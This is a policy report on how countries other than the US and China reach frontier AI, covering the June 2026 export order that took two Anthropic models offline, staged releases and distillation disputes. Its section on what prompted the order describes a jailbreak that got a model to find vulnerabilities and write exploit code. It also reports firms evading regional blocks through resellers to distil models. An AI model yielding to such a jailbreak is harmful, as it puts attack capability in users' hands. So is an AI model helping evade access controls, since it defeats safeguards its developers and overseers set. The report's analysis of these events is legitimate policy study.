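# How countries other than the United States and China could lose access to the most capable AI, and how they could secure it

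## Who makes the most capable AI and how other countries reach it

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, make the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Users in third countries (any country other than those two) mostly reach these systems as a remote service, by sending requests over the internet to computers that the company runs or rents. These users need no special hardware, but they also have no copy of the system to run if the service stops.

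Suppose a hospital in Portugal uses an American model to summarise patient records and draft letters. Several parties outside Portugal could cut off its access. The developer could close the hospital's account or retire the model. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud company, that company could stop supplying them. The US government could restrict what either firm offers to foreigners, as it did in June 2026, when an export order led the developer Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide. The Portuguese government could forbid the hospital to use the service, but could not keep it running. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this kind of access as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw in days. The paper calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", though it adds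 that dependence comes in degrees. How dependent a country is depends largely on how it gets its AI and what hardware it has at home.

### Models, weights and compute

A model is a file of numbers called weights. The largest models have trillions of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Training sets the weights. The developer passes huge amounts of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. In one modest case, the South Korean firm SK Telecom spent about 73 days on the main training run of its A.X K1 model, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS.

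Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Serving a single user takes far fewer chips than training the model does, but somebody has to supply those chips for as long as anyone uses the model. Chips, together with the data centres and electricity they need, are called compute.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, and can copy the weights like any other file. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights and sell only the use of them, while developers of open-weight models publish them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines open-weight models as those that third parties can download, run and adapt without any continuing tie to the provider. Third parties usually cannot rebuild these models, however. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report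 2026* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months without changing.

### Five channels of access

The simplest way to use a model is through a subscription, which lets a doctor or civil servant type requests into a web page or an app. An application programming interface, or API, lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. API access was the most common form of release for the models of 2025, at 45 of the 95 in Stanford HAI's count, followed by unrestricted open weights. A customer can also reach a model through a cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs in a particular place, so that the computing can happen in the customer's own country. A developer may also license a customer to keep a copy of a closed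 model's weights on the customer's own site. Anyone can download an open-weight model.

| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who owns the chips | Whose law applies | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The developer | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer's home country; local rules on use | The developer, its cloud supplier or the developer's home government |
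| API | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The developer or a cloud company | The provider's home country; local rules on use | The developer, the cloud company or their home government |
| US cloud region in the country | The developer and the US cloud company | The US cloud company | The host country and the United States | The developer, the cloud company or the US government; the host government can close the site |
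| Licensed copy of the weights | The customer, under contract | The customer or a local operator | The host country; the licence; US export rules | The developer, by ending the licence or the updates; the US government, by withdrawing export permission |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The user | The user, or a cloud company that rents out chips | The user's country; the licence terms | Nobody can recall the file; a cloud company can cut off rented chips |

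Subscriptions and APIs expose a country to the same firms, but losing them does different damage. A doctor who loses a chat window can go back to writing letters by hand, while a hospital that has built an API into its admissions software loses part of that software. In both cases, the chips running the model often belong to a company other than its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The large cloud companies also sell access to both developers' models directly, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a foreign customer may have a contract with Amazon or Microsoft and none with the model's developer.

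A cloud region run by an American company gives the host government only limited control. The government can enforce its own rules on a building within its borders far more easily than on one abroad. But American law can compel the company to hand over data wherever it keeps them, and the host government cannot make the developer install its next model there. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between being home to a firm and hosting its activity, and point out that neither by itself gives a government control. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam's firms occupy one position, and its territory hosts four.

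A licensed copy gives the customer more control, because the weights sit on its own machines. Unless the developer has built in an expiry mechanism, they will keep working after a dispute, though using them would then breach the contract and perhaps export law. The model would also stay at the version delivered. Developers have reason to grant few such licences, since a single theft from a customer's site would permanently end their control over the weights. Suppliers nonetheless see a market for local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI, which cover domestic infrastructure, data governance and local deployment of models.

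Only downloading an open-weight model gives a country a copy that the supplier cannot take back. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, and they still need chips. Gomes writes that data centres in most countries lack suitable processors for advanced inference, which leaves a choice between running a limited model on ordinary servers and using an API abroad. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model and then rents American cloud chips to run it has replaced one foreign supplier with another. CNAS finds the same substitution across the 185 national projects in its index. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model started from Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta.

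### Where the compute and the best models are

Policy papers often repeat that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. CNAS gives that figure, Woodward and Rogoyski take it from CNAS, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) breaks it down as about 75 per cent American and 15 per cent Chinese. All three draw on Epoch AI's 2025 work, so they do not independently confirm the figure. The underlying study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity but judged the distribution broadly representative.

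Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has since used customs records to track chips. It put 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, as of October 2026. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, nearly double their share in the older estimate. But their position may be getting worse. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported from the same release in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the computing power, because Chinese firms rely on weaker processors.

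American companies also own some of the data centres in third countries. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, so including them could raise the Chinese share considerably but would do little to close the gap with the American companies.

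The best models are even more concentrated. On the capability index in Epoch AI's *Models*, which combines results from many tests, OpenAI and Anthropic held all ten top places in about September 2026, all with closed models. Arena (2026) ranks models by users' votes on everyday conversation, and on 22 November its top ten came from Google, Meta and Anthropic. The two rankings have different leaders, as expected given their different methods, but every model in both top tens comes from the United States. Arena's page presents Chinese models as good value, with MiMo-V2.6-Pro offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price and DeepSeek-V4-Flash offering solid performance at a hundredth.

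The leading developers in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are prominent among Chinese developers, which now lead in open-weight releases. Of the notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 50 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. But "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, and a model can qualify for its historical significance or heavy citation, not only for its performance.

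### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Third countries differ widely in the hardware they host. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first map of these differences in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They listed every cloud region that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023 and checked which Nvidia processors customers could rent in each. They then sorted countries into three groups: Compute North countries host chips suitable for developing models, Compute South countries host chips more useful for running them, and Compute Deserts have no public cloud AI compute.

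Thirty countries had cloud regions with AI processors. The United States and China accounted for 49 of the 101 regions. Fifteen other countries, including Japan, Germany, India and the United Kingdom, offered the A100, a strong training chip from 2020, and 13 more had only the V100, from 2017. Customers could rent the H100, the best chip at the time, in eight American regions and one Dutch one. The census counted regions and chip types but not the number of chips in each region, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. The experts they interviewed thought American regions had more chips of every type, so counting chips would probably have shown a more uneven distribution. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own processors.

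A later census by Oxford researchers added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found AI cloud compute in 33 countries, 24 of them equipped for training and nine for inference only. South Africa was the only host in Africa and Brazil the only one in South America. Argentina, Chile and Peru, which had offered the V100 in 2023, were no longer on the list. The researchers gave their highest grade of sovereignty only to countries where domestic firms run the data centres, which were the United States, China and a handful of European states.

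A country without AI processors in its cloud regions can get them quickly if it has money and American approval. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in 2023, none with AI processors. CNAS now lists an Oracle cluster of more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, built for the emirate's government.

### Middle powers and the rest

A middle power is a country other than the United States or China with enough wealth, industry or market size to bargain over AI. Examples include Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Some smaller economies have unusually strong leverage because of their role in making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the leading AI chips.

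Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", and writers on AI have narrowed the term in different ways. Some mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the paper's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy models there. That definition suits a study of regulation but is too broad for the question of access, since a country can write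 a strict law and still have little that an American developer would mind losing.

Schwab and colleagues count a country as having a frontier developer if, by 30 July 2026, a company headquartered there had trained a model at the threshold set in California's Senate Bill 53, 10²⁶ computing operations. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold, so the two countries are classed as middle powers.

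South Korea's A.X K1 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fiftieth of the Californian threshold. This estimate uses the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). The model uses 33 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on about ten trillion tokens. The threshold is fixed while the leading models keep improving, so a French or Canadian model that crossed it next year would make its country a frontier host by this definition but could still be well behind the best American models.

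The countries in the weakest position have almost no AI chips and little to trade for access. Low-income countries hold less than 0.1 per cent of the world's co-location data-centre capacity (space that operators rent to other firms), according to World Bank figures in The Express Tribune (2026). Participants in a discussion summarised by Deep Tech at Duke said that a country that relies on other people's infrastructure loses its bargaining power over price as well as access. Countries with few chips can download an open-weight model as freely as Germany can, but to run anything beyond a small one they will probably have to rent chips abroad.

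## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

Until 2026 the US government limited foreign access to AI mainly by deciding which countries could buy advanced chips. In June 2026 it restricted the use of two AI models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The restriction applied to users in Britain and Japan as fully as to users in China. Both models were out of service for 18 days.

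### Restricted releases in the spring

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it judged too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the US government and a few dozen security firms and large technology companies, most of them American, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. According to HSF Kramer, the model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. OpenAI then limited its cybersecurity model to selected users too. Most countries other than the United States and China therefore first lost access to a frontier model because of the developers' own caution, two months before the export order.

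On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave the US government a formal role in the release of frontier AI models. The order directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can choose those partners jointly with the government. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

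The 30 days of government review come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. A foreign company outside the group could therefore wait through the review and a second period of unknown length. The order presents early access as a way to strengthen critical infrastructure, and it has no rule on whether foreign companies or governments qualify as trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme also has gaps if major developers decline to join. By the time it came out in July, the Commerce Department had given developers a strong reason to take part.

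### The launch and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside parties helped Anthropic test the safeguards.

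At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, describes an order to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

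Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. An internet address or a payment card may show where a customer lives, but the order restricted access by legal status. For example, it barred a German engineer on a temporary visa in Ohio but not an American working in Berlin.

The order did less damage than it could have because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for most organisations to build it into their systems. The same order would have done much more harm if it had covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year. Some businesses still reported losses. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly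 affected its business.

### What prompted the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, declined to confirm this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

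David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated a serious jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

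Anthropic's description of its models gives some support to the government's position. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept anyone with an account from using those abilities. An official who learned within three days of launch that someone had bypassed the safeguards had reason to worry, even if the flaws found so far were minor.

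Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so new releases would halt across the industry if governments recalled models for this reason. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

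These tests show that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere. A variant of their technique might still have drawn out more dangerous help. On that question, Anthropic could say only that no tester had yet found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The government has not published the evaluation it relied on, so outsiders cannot check its case.

At the hearing, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists considered the safeguards that had supposedly failed to be strong. However, strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and the account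 comes from Anthropic after the two sides had settled.

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth's reaction and these reports make it harder to read the order as a purely technical judgement, though they don't prove a political motive. Some reports also attributed the order to concern about a South Korean partner, but Anthropic's own timeline cites only the Amazon report.

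Banning foreign users was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use one just as well. The government probably targeted foreigners because it was relying on its export powers to deal with a safety problem. No statute clearly allowed it to recall an unsafe model, but the Commerce Department could restrict exports, which must involve a foreigner or a foreign destination. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

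### Partial clearance, GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

The government first eased the order for American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. For the next four days, a foreigner's access to Mythos 5 depended on their employer. A French engineer at an American company on the list could use it, but a French company could not.

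OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, publicly on the same day. At the government's request, it instead released a limited preview to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes them as a small set of US companies. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reported that on 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. Foreign users therefore waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6, although no export letter to OpenAI is publicly known.

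OpenAI complied with a request it was formally free to refuse, two weeks after its main competitor lost two products in one evening. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is well to its right, had reached the same conclusion in June. The evidence is good in the case of OpenAI's launch, because the company delayed at the government's request and went ahead once it had approval, as it would under a licensing system.

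On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with official evaluators, warn quickly of serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. Customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could restore the service there.

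Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 in stages. When the controls ended, only the approved US organisations had it. The licence requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still clearing with the US government which other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, would get access. A day later the company announced that it had restored access to both models, but it did not specify which foreign partners were included.

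Foreign customers had no part in the settlement. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. Bove points out that the company had recently filed for a stock-market listing, which an open fight with the administration could have endangered. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a developer a faster result than a lawsuit. A foreign government that depends on the developer cannot choose between the two, because the licence requirement falls on the American exporter.

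During the shutdown, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on customers' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it collects this data for most users, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, so the company would face much less pressure at home to get the order lifted.

### The export law behind the letter

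The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology go to foreign countries or foreign people. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS publishes a list of most controlled items, so exporters can look up whether a product needs a licence for a given destination. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications.

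BIS can also act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter to tell it that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the online law journal Just Security. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not require sign-off from the other departments and that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but it blocks the transactions until BIS grants a licence.

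Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia is an odd basis for a rule that also covered a Canadian law office, and the firm found no precedent for applying it to every foreigner.

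The ban reached foreigners inside the United States through the doctrine of deemed exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat the disclosure as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. The doctrine plausibly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights, but it is harder to apply to customers, who never see the weights.

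When the Portuguese hospital from the earlier example sends a request to an American model, the text travels to a data centre, which may be in Virginia. The model runs there, and its answer travels back to Portugal while the weights stay in the data centre. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

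Other parts of the regulations support the same reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access alone does not "release" a technology, because it reveals nothing about the technology. The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power to control remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use and was still pending when the letter went out. The bill would have had little purpose if existing law already covered the hospital's request.

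Two arguments could still support the government's position. The first is based on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of what a model can do by collecting enough of its answers, then access is arguably a slow way of handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule.

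Rozenshtein develops the second argument, which concerns the models' answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. Instructions for attacking a power grid might therefore qualify, and the user does receive them. This is the better argument, but it applies only to dangerous answers. No reading of the rule would cover summaries of patient records in Lisbon. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to hold back the dangerous answers, so the legal question again depends on the factual dispute about the jailbreak. The letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

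Legion argues in its lawsuit that the directive exceeded the department's powers under the act, and that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected in sanctions law. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia, so the government might have tried sanctions instead, but the protection for information would have been an obstacle there too. Lutnick ended the controls a week after Legion filed its suit, but BIS has not disowned the theory behind the letter.

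### The AI Diffusion Framework and its withdrawal

The Biden administration had tried to control exports of models through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea, could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most other countries faced caps on their purchases. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were largely barred from buying them.

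The framework also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in the allied countries could obtain the weights on easier terms, and open-weight models were exempt. The rule did not restrict remote use. Portugal was in the middle tier, so a Portuguese firm would have had trouble obtaining a copy of a frontier model to run on its own machines, but it could have kept using the same model through an API.

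In May 2025, shortly before most of the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Its next action against foreign access to models was a private letter to one company. Chris McGuire, a guest on the policy podcast ChinaTalk, remarked that the administration was declining to enforce the earlier controls on models while introducing new ones.

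The difference was large for middle powers. Under the framework, an ally could look up its tier and the privileges that came with it. The June letter gave allies no privileges and treated Japanese and Russian citizens the same. It also restricted remote services, the cheapest and most common form of access, which the framework had left open even to middle-tier countries. The framework would have done more lasting harm to countries outside the top tier, because its limits on chips had no end date. But governments could have planned around a published rule, which they could not do with a letter that set a 90-minute deadline.

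### Who decides in December 2026

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended, and foreign users have had access to Fable 5 since 1 July. GPT-5.6 was cleared for general release a week later. Only selected partners can use the less restricted Mythos models. The 2 June order is the main framework for the next frontier models, and the details that matter most to foreigners are secret.

| Kind of model | What foreign users can get | Who decides |
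|---|---|---|
| Closed model on general release, such as Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 | The ordinary service, wherever the developer offers it | The developer, unless the Commerce Department sends a new letter |
| Closed model for selected partners, such as Mythos 5 | Access only for organisations chosen as partners | The developer, in coordination with the US government |
| New model that the NSA's director classes as "covered", if its developer takes part in the review | No general access during the government's review or any period reserved for trusted partners | The NSA's director classes the model; the developer and the government choose the partners |
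| Open-weight model | The weights themselves | The developer that publishes them |

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied government could therefore be ineligible for early access without knowing it.

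The choice of partners is also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so outsiders cannot judge who is eligible. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants independent research centres to check the assessments and a public agency to publish criteria for partners. Those criteria would help third countries most if they stated whether a foreign hospital network or electricity grid could qualify, since the order's stated aim of protecting critical infrastructure would apply to an ally's grid too.

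A developer may still decline to take part in the review. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order.

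## Why access could narrow again

The June order has ended, but the reasons for restricting foreign users remain. Some already affect foreign customers, because developers release models in stages to limit misuse and check who their customers are to prevent copying. Other restrictions are still mostly forecasts. Developers short of chips might serve foreigners last, and the US government might trade access for concessions in other areas.

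Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, made the pessimistic case in *Cut Off* in May 2026, a month before the order. He predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective because security fears, limited computing power and government involvement reinforce one another. In *Import Imperatives*, published that April, he had sorted the harm an importing country might suffer into three levels of severity.

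| Grade of harm | Leicht's comparison | What could cause it | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or worse terms | A software company that exploits customers who cannot easily leave | Scarce chips; reliance on one supplier | The rising cost of using the newest models, which Americans pay too |
| Rationed supply | OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | Scarce chips; staged release | The wait of at least 12 days for GPT-5.6 |
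| Full cut-off | Russia | An export order; a regional block | The 18-day loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Countries cannot stockpile AI as they can oil, so rationing would hurt them immediately. Leicht called a full cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Two months later, Washington imposed one on two models. The episode was too short to show whether he was right about the damage, but the risk did not deter the officials who sent the letter.

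### Staged release

Giving defenders a model with strong cyber abilities before anyone else is a sensible precaution, but developers and US officials have mostly chosen American organisations as early users, so foreign ones tend to wait longest. A bank in Singapore still benefits when an American software company uses the model to repair a product that both countries use. But the bank can't use the model to repair the code it wrote for itself until it gets access too.

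Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way in April, and OpenAI followed with a similar programme called Daybreak. Leicht expects such releases to develop into a fixed sequence. US security agencies would get a new model first, then selected defenders, most of them American, and then companies that pass strict customer checks. Everyone else would get the model a few months after its development, often through a chat window or coding tool instead of an API. They would get unrestricted use only after the next model had entered the sequence.

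Events since May fit the early stages of this forecast better than the later ones. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government had begun deciding which companies get early access, a choice the developers used to make (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Companies are keen to join the trusted-partner programme, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how it works.

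GPT-5.6 was restricted for less than two weeks before the administration cleared it for a broad launch, and foreign customers could then buy the ordinary service. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the procedure but objected to it, saying that government control of access should not become the long-term default. So there is good evidence of staged release, but not of delays of several months for models meant for general sale.

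### Distillation and identity checks

A developer can distil a strong model, the teacher, without access to its weights. The developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, discards the poor answers, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce answers like the good ones.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini to assemble 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation lets a developer pay for an expensive answer once and use it in training many times, but it cannot reproduce everything the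 original model can do, and the developer still needs advanced chips.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024. To get around regional blocks, the companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of go-betweens called "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers.

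China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use, and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and threatened countermeasures.

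Like the Chinese government, the American agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. The agencies object that the Chinese companies evaded blocks and broke the developers' terms of use to get the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. An American firm that distils a Chinese open-weight model has no block to evade, since anyone can download the weights.

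They disagree more about how much the practice has helped Chinese companies. The agencies call it the core of those companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

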